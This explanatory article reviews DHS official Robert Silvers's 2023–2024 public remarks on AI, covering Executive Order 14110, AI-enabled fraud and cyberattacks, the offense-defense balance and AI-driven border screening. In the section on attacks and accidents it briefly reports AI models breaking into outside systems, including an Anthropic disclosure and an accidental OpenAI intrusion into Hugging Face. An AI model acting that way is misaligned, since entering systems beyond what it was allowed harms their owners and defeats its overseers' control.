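# Robert Silvers on artificial intelligence and homeland security

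## Silvers's job and the record of what he said

Robert Silvers is an American lawyer who served as Under Secretary for Policy at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) from August 2021 to December 2024. DHS handles border control, airport screening, disaster response and the security of civilian computer networks, and includes the Coast Guard and the Secret Service. In 2023 and 2024, while the Biden administration was working out its approach to artificial intelligence, Silvers spoke publicly about what attackers might do with AI, what DHS was doing with it, and how far the government should regulate it.

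### The policy office

Silvers's full title was Under Secretary for Strategy, Policy, and Plans. The Senate confirmed him on August 5, 2021, according to the official biography on the Milken Institute's page *Rob Silvers*. The statute that created the post, *Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans* in the U.S. Code, makes its holder the principal policy adviser to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the leader of policy development and strategic planning across the department. The heads of the department's agencies must coordinate with the office when they set or change policy. The statute does not list running those agencies among the office's functions.

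That arrangement has not always worked well. DHS was formed in 2003 by merging 22 agencies. Three years before Silvers arrived, the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that the policy office was effective at strategy but had difficulty developing and aligning policies because DHS had not clearly defined who was responsible for what (GAO, 2018). Silvers led a staff of 300, according to Ropes & Gray, the law firm he later joined.

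Silvers's statements on AI were more authoritative on some subjects than on others. His office had a duty to coordinate the guidance that he said DHS would issue. But when he described the software that border officers use, he was reporting on an operation that someone else ran. He credited the department's AI priorities to his superior, Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas, who was responsible for setting them.

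He came to AI through cybersecurity law. In the Obama administration he was DHS's deputy chief of staff and its Assistant Secretary for Cyber Policy, a job that covered dealings with private companies, the federal response to cyber incidents, and diplomacy on cybersecurity and emerging technology. He then became a partner at the law firm Paul Hastings, where he worked on cybersecurity, data privacy and government security reviews of foreign investments, and founded and chaired the firm's AI practice. After returning to government as Under Secretary, he chaired the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents. The Record reported in *Senior DHS official who launched cyber safety review board departs* that his last day at DHS was December 18, 2024, about a month before the change of administration.

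### What Executive Order 14110 asked of DHS

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, on October 30, 2023. Much of DHS's share of the work concerned critical infrastructure. A 2001 law, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, defines this as physical and virtual systems so vital to the country that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government counts 16 sectors, listed in *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that deals with them. Silvers's usual examples were the power grid, the water supply, hospitals and financial markets. The official list also includes dams, farming, chemical plants, emergency services, information technology and commercial facilities such as stadiums, so most of the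 American economy is connected to it in some way.

The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave agencies responsible for infrastructure sectors 90 days to send the Secretary of Homeland Security an assessment of how AI might make their sector more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks or cyberattacks. Within 180 days, the Secretary had to incorporate the AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, into safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators.

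Within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, the president's national security adviser and budget director were to coordinate other agencies' work toward making all or suitable parts of the guidelines mandatory. DHS announced the guidelines on April 29, 2024, in a release that marked the order's 180-day point (DHS (2024)). Counted from that day, the 240 days ended around December 25, a week after Silvers left.

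A separate part of the order gave DHS 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with biological weapons as the main worry. DHS had to consult the Department of Energy, AI laboratories, academics and outside evaluators, then send the president a report identifying the types of AI model that might pose such risks and recommending ways to regulate or oversee them. It submitted the report by the same April date. The order also required DHS to design stress tests for the screening of purchases of synthetic DNA and similar material. This screening is meant to catch customers who ask for dangerous sequences.

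DHS also had to set up an advisory board on AI safety and security. It had to run a pilot project using AI, including large language models, to find and fix vulnerabilities in civilian government systems, and report the results within 270 days. The department's fact sheet, which FEDagent summarized in *DHS Poised to Play Key Role Under Artificial Intelligence Order* (2023), listed two more duties, a program against the theft of AI-related intellectual property and faster handling of visa petitions for foreign AI specialists.

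Silvers described these tasks in February 2024, and his account differs from the order's text in a few places. He named the infrastructure guidance, the biological risk and the advisory board. He said the guidance would be for AI model developers as well as infrastructure companies, whereas the order mentions only owners and operators. He left out the pilot project and the step toward mandatory rules. None of this is sinister in a short talk, but anyone who knew the order only from him would have thought it softer than it was. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, the order's entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct.

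### The statements, by date

Six public occasions on which Silvers discussed AI have left some trace.

| Date | Occasion | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| October 4, 2023 | AI DC conference of the Institute for Critical Infrastructure Technology (ICIT), Arlington, Virginia | Press reports with quotations |
| February 12, 2024 | State of the Net, a technology policy conference | Full transcript |
| May 2024 | Interview with the magazine *Worth* at the Milken Institute's Global Conference, Los Angeles | Video and a short summary with two quotations |
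| May 7, 2024 | Panel on AI regulation at the same conference | Program entry, a brief press mention and the organizer's video link |
| August 1, 2024 | Interview at the Washington AI Network | Podcast recording and the host's summary with quotations |
| November 18 or 19, 2024 | Techonomy 24, New York | Podcast recording and a summary without quotations on AI |

Silvers promised guidance for infrastructure companies at the ICIT conference, almost four weeks before the president's executive order formally required it. Reporters gave the day only as a Wednesday, but Edwards's *Robert Silvers* (2023), a follow-up dated October 5, places the conference on October 4.

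Three outlets covered the talk. Federal News Network's *DHS sees need to be 'aggressive adopters' of AI tools* has the longest quotations, but it mixes remarks from the talk with remarks from its reporter's interview with Silvers on the sidelines. In that article and in GovCIO Media's *DHS Wants to Be an AI Early Adopter* (2023), Silvers wants DHS at the vanguard of setting rules "for our own programs". Nextgov's *DHS to release AI guidance for critical infrastructure* (2023) paraphrases this as regulatory frameworks for AI "within and outside of the agency", which is a much larger ambition. Silvers also said that no catastrophic AI-driven cyberattack had succeeded, "at least not yet, or that we're aware of", as Federal News Network quotes him. Nextgov's paraphrase keeps the "yet" but omits "that we're aware of".

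This matters most for Nextgov's report that Silvers said pending regulation would mandate certain baseline levels of safety and security. The wording is again the reporter's, and neither of the other two articles has anything like it. The statement fits the order that Biden signed later that month, so Silvers may well have said something similar, but the report is weak evidence of how firmly he put it.

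State of the Net's *Fireside Chat with Under Secretary Robert Silvers* (2024) is a nine-page transcript of his conversation with Shane Tews, president of the consultancy Logan Circle Strategies, followed by questions from the audience. Nobody seems to have polished it, since it contains slips such as "Rob Silver" in the introduction. It is especially useful because readers can see what Silvers was answering and how he hedged. He covered the executive order, China, cyber offense and defense, the war in Ukraine, international governance and facial recognition. Where another source disagrees with the transcript about his views in early 2024, the transcript should take precedence.

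Three months later, Worth (2024) filmed an interview with Silvers at the Milken conference and published a summary of a few paragraphs. One of the summary's two direct quotations is his view that some regulation of AI in the United States is "probably inevitable". The magazine paraphrases the reasoning around it.

He also sat on a panel there about who should regulate AI, called *AI's Ethical Frontier* (Milken Institute, 2024). The other speakers included Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, and the musician will.i.am. Worth's roundup of the conference gives the panel only a few lines. According to the roundup, the speakers discussed whether federal or state rules were the better path, and will.i.am talked with a chatbot he had made. It does not report which side Silvers took. A fuller account would be valuable because Silvers spoke for a federal department and Bonta's office enforces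 state law. The institute's biography of Silvers lists a second, invitation-only panel on cybersecurity but does not indicate whether AI came up.

The August interview with Tammy Haddad, founder of the Washington AI Network, came out as a podcast episode two days later (Audioboom's *Rob Silvers, DHS Under Secretary for Policy, on domestic threats*, 2024). For the written summary, Washington AI Network (2024) selected quotations about China and the use of machine learning at the border, and shortened some of them with ellipses. The podcast's description also lists holding technology companies accountable as a topic, but the written summary includes no quotations about it.

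Silvers spoke at Techonomy 24 in New York on November 18 or 19, 2024, after the presidential election and with a month left in his job. GarysGuide's *Techonomy 24* (2024), an event listing, includes him among the speakers and gives November 18 as the opening day, at Civic Hall. Worth's *Aloe Blacc Concert at Techonomy 24* (2024) puts the closing reception on the evening of November 19. Jim McCann, who interviewed Silvers there, reissued the conversation as a podcast and wrote that it had taken place "last month" (McCann (2024), in *Securing America's Future*). None of these sources gives the day of the session. According to the organizer's summary, Worth's *Robert Silvers*, he discussed AI as pivotal for both defense and offense in cybersecurity, though "pivotal" may be the summarizer's own word.

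### Policy, forecast and opinion

On stage, Silvers often announced policy, made predictions and gave personal views in the same answer. These three kinds of statement deserve different treatment.

His announcements are the most reliable part of the record. He told the ICIT audience, "We're going to be issuing that kind of guidance," and DHS issued it seven months later. His descriptions of what the department was already doing, such as using AI to detect fentanyl shipments, are also checkable, but as a senior official he had good reason to pick the successes.

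How confident Silvers sounded is a poor guide to how reliable his forecasts are. At State of the Net he said flatly that AI would cure cancer, a subject on which an Under Secretary for homeland security has no special knowledge. He hedged with "probably" when he predicted American regulation of AI, which is much closer to his own work. Neither prediction was a commitment by DHS.

Silvers said of gloomy talk about AI, "I don't believe in that kind of conversation". In February and again in August 2024, he said that the United States was ahead of China in AI but that its lead was not secure. This was an informed opinion, since China policy was part of his portfolio and Tews mentioned that he had just returned from China, but he did not say either time how large the lead was or how he measured it.

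Whether Silvers said "I" or "we" helps a little in telling his own views from the administration's, but fairly often it doesn't. When asked whether the United States would join a world body for AI, he began with what "we" were doing in talks with other countries. He then said "I think it's an open question" what global governance would look like, and in the same sentence began listing the administration's policies: guardrails, voluntary commitments from companies, and more of those talks.

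When a reporter at the same event asked about a breach at the Government Accountability Office, Silvers replied, "I don't have anything to add on that." Someone in his position may know of incidents he cannot mention, so his silence about a threat is only weak evidence that DHS was not worried about it.

### After DHS

Silvers joined Ropes & Gray in May 2025. He co-chairs the firm's national security practice and is also a partner in its privacy and cybersecurity practice. His work includes advising companies on AI security. In August 2025 he joined the board of directors of the Artificial Intelligence Ethics Council, according to the firm. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and the entrepreneur John Hope Bryant founded the council in 2023 and co-chair it. Altman had also served on the advisory board that DHS set up under the executive order.

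Both appointments came after every statement in the table, so neither was a conflict of interest at the time. Silvers's legal work before DHS is probably more relevant, because his practice served large technology companies. His profile at Ropes & Gray lists work for five of the world's 25 largest technology companies before he joined that firm. A lawyer with that background has some reason to stay on good terms with the industry, and Silvers did argue for close partnership with it. But the administration also took that position, and nothing in the record suggests that he would have said anything different if his career prospects had been different.

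In the same profile, his law firm places him "at the forefront" of developing AI security regulations while at DHS. In May 2024, however, he told Worth that the United States was relying on voluntary agreements and that regulation would probably come later. The interview is the better source on what he thought in office, because the profile is the firm's advertisement for a partner.

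## AI in cyberattacks, fraud and disinformation

DHS guidelines issued in April 2024 divide the risks of AI to critical infrastructure into three categories, which SecurityWeek reproduced with their definitions. "Attacks using AI" are physical attacks or computer intrusions that someone plans, improves or scales up with AI. "Attacks targeting AI systems" are aimed at the AI that an infrastructure company relies on. "Failures in AI design and implementation" are malfunctions that happen because someone planned, built or ran an AI system badly. DHS used the same categories in a longer framework later that year, according to Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure*.

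Silvers did not use this scheme in any surviving quotation, but his warnings fit it easily enough. Most of them concern attacks using AI.

### Fraud, deepfakes and biological weapons

In the State of the Net transcript from February 2024, Silvers said DHS was seeing fraud tools built on large language models that helped criminals with phishing and business email compromise. In phishing, a criminal sends a message that appears to come from someone the recipient trusts, such as a bank or an employer, to get a password or install malicious software. In business email compromise, the criminal poses as an executive or a supplier and asks an employee to pay a false invoice or send payments to a new bank account. Silvers said the models made these messages look more realistic and let criminals send them at scale.

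Before language models, criminals largely had to choose between sending a million clumsy copies of one message and spending an afternoon researching one finance director. A model can write a fluent, personal message at almost no cost, so criminals can now attempt targeted fraud widely. Models also help with the research. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers asking models to map the hierarchies of large companies, especially in finance, security and human resources, so that they could write to the right people.

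Silvers's description was accurate for its time. Kutscher (2026), of Google's security consultancy Mandiant, wrote that attackers first used AI mainly to draft phishing emails and fix code, and that by the end of 2025 they were building language models into malicious software. This confirms how criminals used AI, but not how much more money they made by using it.

In the transcript, Silvers discussed disinformation in only one sentence, saying that hostile states were experimenting with AI to make deepfakes and other disinformation that might destabilize the United States. Four months earlier, Nextgov reported his remarks on Chinese disinformation campaigns but did not connect those campaigns to AI.

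A deepfake is a realistic fake recording or image made with AI. Copying a particular person's voice convincingly used to take a gifted mimic. AI makes such copies inexpensive, and a propagandist can produce many versions for different audiences. The propagandist still has to get them to those audiences.

A few weeks before Silvers spoke, a robocall that seemed to use President Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire to "save your vote" for November and skip the state's primary. DHS cited the call in a bulletin of May 17, 2024, which ABC News obtained. Margolin and Pezenik (2024) reported in *DHS warns of threats to election posed by artificial intelligence* that the bulletin's analysts thought the timing of a fake could matter as much as its content, because officials need time to expose it. The passages that ABC published include no estimate of how many voters had heard or believed a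 fake.

Two years later, Google still reported modest results. Its May 2026 report describes a pro-Russian campaign that appears to have cloned journalists' voices and added the audio to real news footage. Propagandists from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia were also using AI to produce political material, but Google found that their attempts to use its tools had not created "breakthrough capabilities" for influence campaigns. Silvers's word "experimentation" has held up fairly well, although Google tracked what propagandists made and not whether it changed how people voted.

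At State of the Net, Silvers mentioned biological weapons in one sentence of his account of the executive order, saying that AI could "potentially" help develop new synthetic ones. He cited no case. Mary Ellen Callahan, whose DHS office dealt with weapons of mass destruction, said in GZERO's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that AI would "lower barriers to entry for all actors". Silvers's remark covers only the danger that AI will help experts design new pathogens, making the worst possible attack worse. AI that coaches beginners would increase the number of people who could attempt an attack, and a government might need different safeguards against that.

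### Attacks on AI systems, and accidents

Silvers discussed the other two DHS categories briefly and almost together. He wanted AI in infrastructure protected "from attack, or from accidents, that can cause real physical world consequences". According to GovCIO Media, the guidance he had promised at the ICIT conference was also meant to help companies withstand adversarial attacks. He gave no example of an attack on an AI system.

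Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that in March 2026 a criminal group claimed to have compromised several widely used software packages, including LiteLLM, which companies use to connect their programs to AI models. The group planted code that stole passwords and access keys, then made money from them through partnerships with extortion gangs. Attackers targeted the software around the leading models, having found no breakthrough way past the models' core security. A power company could therefore choose its model carefully and still be exposed through a connector it had hardly thought about.

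Silvers's remedy for accidents was to design systems that fail "safely not catastrophically". The closest he came to citing a real case was the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company crashed Windows computers around the world. He told the Washington AI Network that it was "a very stark reminder" of how much the internet and technology do for people. The outage was neither an attack nor a failure of AI, but it showed how widely one supplier's mistake can cause disruption.

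In the transcript and the published quotations, Silvers discusses AI as a tool that criminals misuse or that breaks down, never as a system pursuing aims of its own. Some later incidents are harder to classify this way. *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says* (Starks, 2026) notes that in September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed a fourth case in which one of its models had broken into outside systems. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* takes its title from another case. An accidental break-in belongs in DHS's category of failures, but it looks very much like an attack to the company whose systems are broken into. The break-in alone does not show whether the model has aims of its own.

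### Whether defenders had gained more

People often asked Silvers whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, a question that security researchers call the offense-defense balance. He said that defenders had gained more so far, that nobody knew of a catastrophic attack that used AI, and that the eventual winner was undecided. These claims are independent. Nextgov combined the first two by presenting the lack of a catastrophe as what Silvers meant by AI's stronger effect on defense, but attackers could be gaining faster than defenders without having caused a catastrophe yet.

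In October 2023 Silvers said that AI had had a "stronger impact, to date, on network defense than offense", according to Federal News Network. By February 2024 he was saying that he saw more promising defensive use in companies and government than harmful use by adversaries. He wisely called this a snapshot. Officials will tend to see more of the defensive use because security companies advertise their AI products while criminals hide theirs. Widespread use also does not show that the benefit is large.

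One of the two defensive uses he cited was detecting anomalies in network traffic. Software learns what normal activity looks like on a network, then flags departures from it, such as an accountant's computer sending out gigabytes of data at night. A large network produces far too much traffic for people to read, and much of what looks odd is harmless, so the software is valuable for sorting through it. This use probably favors defenders, who know their own networks better than an intruder does.

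The other was scanning code for vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an intruder in. The defenders' advantage is much less secure here, because an attacker can run the same scan. Scanning helps defenders only if they find the flaw first and repair it in time.

Data from 2026 partly support Silvers. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. According to Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity concluded that AI was more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

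The 1.3% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a criminal who uses AI to find a flaw has no reason to report it or to mention the AI. A list of flaws credited to AI will therefore consist mostly of defenders' discoveries. Another of Garrity's figures is better evidence. Among the flaws that attackers exploited, the share they had used by the day of publication fell from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. If AI were mainly helping attackers find flaws before defenders did, that share should have risen.

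The percentages also fall partly because the total number of recorded flaws has grown so much. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by November 18. Victims care about how many flaws attackers use, and that number is rising by Google's count. In *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026) in *Google*. That is about two-thirds more per month. Google evidently counts more strictly than VulnCheck, so each total should be compared only with the same source's earlier years.

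Attackers are also getting faster at exploiting flaws once they are public. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, according to VulnCheck. Google's researchers thought that attackers might be using AI to compare old and new versions of software and work out what a patch had fixed. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software. Within four days of the flaw's disclosure, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and five more groups were doing so within the week. Although the discovery was defensive work, customers who were slow to install the patch were worse off for a while.

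### No known catastrophe

Silvers had stronger grounds for saying that, as far as DHS knew, no catastrophic AI-enabled cyberattack had occurred. People notice when a city loses power or a bank stops paying out, and DHS would normally hear about it, so the absence of such reports is good evidence that no such attack had taken place.

A lack of detected cases is poor evidence that attackers were not using AI, because the victim of a fraudulent email sees the email and not the software that wrote it. In May 2026 Google reported what it believed was the first AI-built "zero-day exploit" it had caught in criminal hands, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw before the software's maker knows about it. Google had "high confidence" that AI was involved, mostly for stylistic reasons. The code was full of textbook explanations and contained a severity score that the model had invented, both of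 which the criminals could have deleted.

The flaw in this case let an intruder who already had a password skip the second login step in a popular administration tool, and the criminals planned to use it on a mass scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned the tool's maker and thought its discovery may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' errors probably also hindered the attack.

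Attackers may also have prepared attacks that they have not yet launched. At the ICIT conference, Silvers said there was increasing evidence that China was "establishing presence in critical infrastructure networks", beyond its long-standing espionage. He did not say that AI had helped China gain this access. Unused access causes no outage, so it would not appear in any count of catastrophic attacks.

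Since then, attackers have gone well past the "experimenting" that Silvers described. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a suspected Chinese group used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents switched between scanning tools and checked for weaknesses with little human direction, though Google did not report how far the group got. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, writes that by September 2026 Google was describing a wider move from simple prompting to more autonomous use of AI in live operations.

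Tests show how quickly AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks has grown. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote in 2026 that the best models of two years earlier, around the time Silvers was speaking, could barely complete beginners' tasks. In tests on vulnerable networks, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, carried out multi-stage attacks that would take professionals days. The institute had told the model to attack and given it access, and a test network is easier to attack than a well-defended company. Still, anyone reassured in 2024 by the lack of a catastrophe was relying on evidence about much weaker systems.

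### Ukraine's defenses

Shane Tews asked Silvers whether companies and the government were really preparing for what AI might bring, or whether some were "sitting ducks". He replied that the country was not where it wanted to be on cybersecurity, but that an organization willing to invest could protect itself. His main example of successful defense came from the war in Ukraine.

As Silvers told it, the Ukrainian government saw Russian forces massing on the border and rapidly increased its spending on digital defense. It moved many of its systems and data from data centers in Ukraine to the cloud. It brought in Microsoft, Mandiant and other Western companies, and worked with the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and its allies. When the invasion came, some Russian cyberattacks succeeded, but the Ukrainians repelled far more than anyone had expected. He said Russia now had to use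 missiles, which are expensive and scarce, to take out the power grid.

This is a reasonable argument that well-funded preparation can work. It is weaker evidence of how well it works, because Silvers gave no numbers and "more than anyone expected" depends on what people expected. Russia may also have preferred missiles because restoring a backup can't repair the damage they do. A small water utility in the United States cannot call on Microsoft and several allied governments for help.

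The example provides very little evidence about AI. Silvers did not mention AI in the story, and the preparations took place before attackers had the tools of 2026. At most, the example suggests that the same measures would also help against a faster attacker.

In his talk at Techonomy 24, Silvers said that strong defenses often send attackers to less protected targets, according to Worth's summary. That gives each company a good reason to invest in defense, but if the attackers just move to another target in the country, the country gains less than the company does.

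### "The jury is still out"

Silvers predicted wins for both sides, which would be true of almost any outcome. Later evidence is more specific about where each side might win, and much of it concerns Anthropic's model Mythos Preview. The model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic restricted access to it and started Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies and open-source developers use it to secure their software.

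Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguished finding a flaw from writing code that exploits it, two skills that people tend to blur when discussing the model. For exploitation, the research group combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

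The gain in finding flaws was harder to establish. At 21 notable organizations, disclosures of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, which is heavily audited software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms overall and better judged which flaws were serious.

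Finding flaws helps defenders only once someone fixes them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck also traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of two that attackers had exploited.

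The gap is real but smaller than those figures suggest. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software. It omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own products. Delays are also likely to be worst in open-source projects, because their maintainers often lack the staff to handle a large number of reports.

Large companies are struggling too. The Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order* (2026) provides a summary and transcript of a June 2026 panel on the subject, which Tews moderated. Ari Schwartz, who runs the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, said that one company in Glasswing had gone from about 50 urgent repairs two years earlier to 40 a day. This is a secondhand account of one unnamed company, whose software may be unusual. Elizabeth Chernow of Comcast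 said that more AI does not simply clear the backlog, because her industry has to test each repair to make sure it does not break something else.

Schwartz called the short-term outlook "unfathomably bad" but thought that AI could eventually eliminate many common flaws, partly by helping programmers write safer code. Kate Charlet of Google also expected a difficult year or so before defenders might gain the advantage. Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*, reported that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, described the present as a "defenders' window" that was closing. Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, so they would gain from the increased spending they called for.

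The length of the window depends partly on who can use the strongest models. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their best hacking capabilities, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. Epoch AI cites an estimate that one such model, GLM 5.2, had roughly the same hacking ability as models released 4 to 7 months earlier by companies that restrict access.

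## AI for border screening, airports and government work

Silvers told the ICIT conference that DHS should be "early and aggressive adopters" of AI, according to GovCIO Media. Apart from network defense, he had two main uses in mind. Fentanyl is so compact that officers struggle to find it, and he thought AI could help them decide what to search. He also expected AI to make airport screening quicker and more accurate.

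When Tews asked Silvers at State of the Net what excited him about AI, he talked about life outside DHS. He said people could hand routine tasks to AI and spend their time on better work. Someone who grew up with nobody to teach them to write a résumé could produce a good one with a chatbot. That benefit is real but will shrink as other applicants use chatbots too, because employers compare résumés.

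Silvers disliked "doom and gloom" about AI but acknowledged its dangers, bringing up biological weapons in the same answer. His case for rapid adoption also depends on whether the safeguards work as well as the tools. DHS was to write rules for its own AI as it adopted the technology, and he told Federal News Network that protecting civil rights, civil liberties and privacy would be "at the forefront".

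### From travel history to a search

In August 2024 Silvers told the Washington AI Network that models at the border were looking for anomalies in factors "including a vehicle's travel history." DHS's chief information officer had explained the process to Congress the year before. More than 40,000 passenger vehicles a day enter the country at San Ysidro in San Diego, according to *How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (Hysen, 2023). Their drivers generally send no information ahead, so the officer at the booth has less than a minute to judge each car from the driver's behavior and the available records.

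As a car approaches, the model checks its record of earlier crossings for suspicious patterns and alerts the officer if it finds one. In the case Hysen described, this took less than 1.4 seconds. The officer considers the alert and decides whether to send the car to secondary inspection, where other officers can question the driver, X-ray the car, bring in a dog or take panels apart.

Hysen did not reveal which patterns trigger an alert, presumably because smugglers would then avoid them. A hypothetical example is a car that crossed every weekday at 7 a.m. for a year, then started crossing at midnight and going back within the hour.

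In the case Hysen described, the officers found packages containing more than 75 kilograms of narcotics in the car's rear quarter panels and gas tank. They arrested the driver and passenger. Hysen said that without the model, the officer would have had no reason to look harder at the car.

Silvers also cited a stop that yielded 75 kilos of narcotics, which Washington AI Network summarized as a recent success. This was very probably the same stop, which would make it more than ten months old by then. Neither account identifies the drugs as fentanyl.

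### Seizures and false alarms

Hysen told Congress that referrals from the models had led to 240 seizures so far that year. He did not say how many referrals there had been or how many smugglers the models had missed, and both numbers are needed to judge how well the models work.

Suppose, for example, that 100,000 vehicles cross the border and 50 of them carry drugs. A model catches 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

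| Invented example | Carrying drugs | Not carrying drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | about 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 98,950 |

Only about one in 26 flagged cars carries drugs. The model is still very useful, because officers who picked cars at random would find drugs in one of every 2,000. Whether it is worth using depends largely on what happens to the thousand drivers who are flagged but have no drugs.

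A useless model that flagged the same number of cars at random would still catch about one smuggler per 200,000 vehicles, or one roughly every five days with San Ysidro's traffic, so officials could soon describe an impressive seizure by that model too.

The best published audit covers a different tool, the X-ray machines that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS agency at the crossings, uses to scan whole vehicles. GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025) reports that more than 98.4 million passenger vehicles entered the country by land in fiscal year 2024. In February 2025, CBP was scanning about 9% of passenger vehicles arriving at the southwest border. Its new drive-through scanners for passenger cars contributed to 48 seizures over a year, totaling more than 1,100 kilograms of drugs.

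These are again counts of successes. GAO found that CBP had not clearly defined or reported results for two of its three key performance measures. One required officers to inspect every "high-risk" commercial vehicle and cargo container, but CBP had not clearly defined that term.

CBP officers were also still reading the X-ray images themselves, although Hysen had told Congress that AI would take over the first review. On April 30, 2026, CBP was asking companies for information about tools that could help with this, according to CDO Magazine's *US Customs and Border Protection Seeks AI Tools* (2026).

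Fighting fentanyl also requires investigators who can pursue the suppliers, and better alerts at the booth would not make up for failures in that work. *‘Atrocious’ tech hurt ICE investigation branch efforts to counter fentanyl influx* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that DHS's inspector general found the investigative branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had spent millions of dollars developing inadequate tools while shifting from drug cases to immigration enforcement.

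Every driver has to stop at a border crossing, so a false alarm there mostly causes delay. Inland, it can cause a stop that would not otherwise have happened. Tau and Burke (2025) investigated an inland program for the Associated Press in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*. Cameras read license plates along American roads, and an algorithm flags cars by their origin, destination and route. Border Patrol agents may then ask local police to find a reason to pull the driver over. Like the models that Silvers praised, this program looks for suspicious travel, but it is unclear whether they share any software.

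After a request from Border Patrol, police in Texas stopped a truck driver named Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. They found no contraband but arrested him over the cash he was carrying, which his employer said came from customers. Prosecutors never charged him. The employer estimated spending $20,000 on legal fees to clear the driver's name and recover the trailer.

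Estimates of the program's success vary widely. One former agent said it found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns were suspicious. A former official elsewhere knew of no successful stop based on plate patterns alone. A sheriff's deputy who had searched another innocent driver's car said "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". If he meant it literally, one search in ten found something, which is a higher rate than the invented model's but still means that nine innocent people had their cars searched for each find.

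### "Compared to what we do now"

At the ICIT conference, Silvers said people should judge any use of AI by asking what the safety risks are "in absolute terms" and, as Nextgov quoted him, "how safe is that compared to what we do now?"

This is a good but limited test. Officers also miss smugglers and search innocent people, so a model's errors alone are not enough reason to reject it. Asking about absolute risk guards against the opposite mistake of accepting a dangerous system because the old one was even worse.

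To apply the test, DHS has to know how well current practice works. It could inspect some cars at random, then compare what officers find in them with what they find in cars picked out by an alert or by an officer's own suspicion. The figures from Hysen and GAO are not enough to make that comparison. Evidence on facial recognition is also incomplete. GAO found in 2024 that accuracy had improved in laboratories but that there were few rigorous field studies of it across demographic groups, according to *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026), a post on Bureaucracy Times, a small blog critical of the program.

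Comparing total errors can also hide who is affected by them. Suppose officers wrongly send 1,000 drivers a week to inspection and a model would wrongly send just as many. The officers' mistakes might be spread across all kinds of drivers, while the model's fall repeatedly on the same few hundred people whose jobs or families take them across the border at odd hours. The officers' mistakes could instead be the more concentrated ones, since officers have prejudices. DHS would have to count errors by group to find out.

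A flaw in a shared model also affects every lane at once, not just the lane of one officer with a bad habit. Because automated checks cost so little, an agency may make many more of them. A system that is more accurate than an officer on each car will still cause more wrongful searches if it examines a hundred times as many cars.

DHS's usual safeguard is that a person makes the final decision. Just Security found that in many cases the department appeared to treat a tool as having no impact on rights if a human reviewed its output. That would be reasonable if reviewers often overruled the tool, but an officer with an alert on the screen and a line of cars waiting has little reason to. DHS could publish how often reviewers overrule these tools.

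### The exchange on facial recognition

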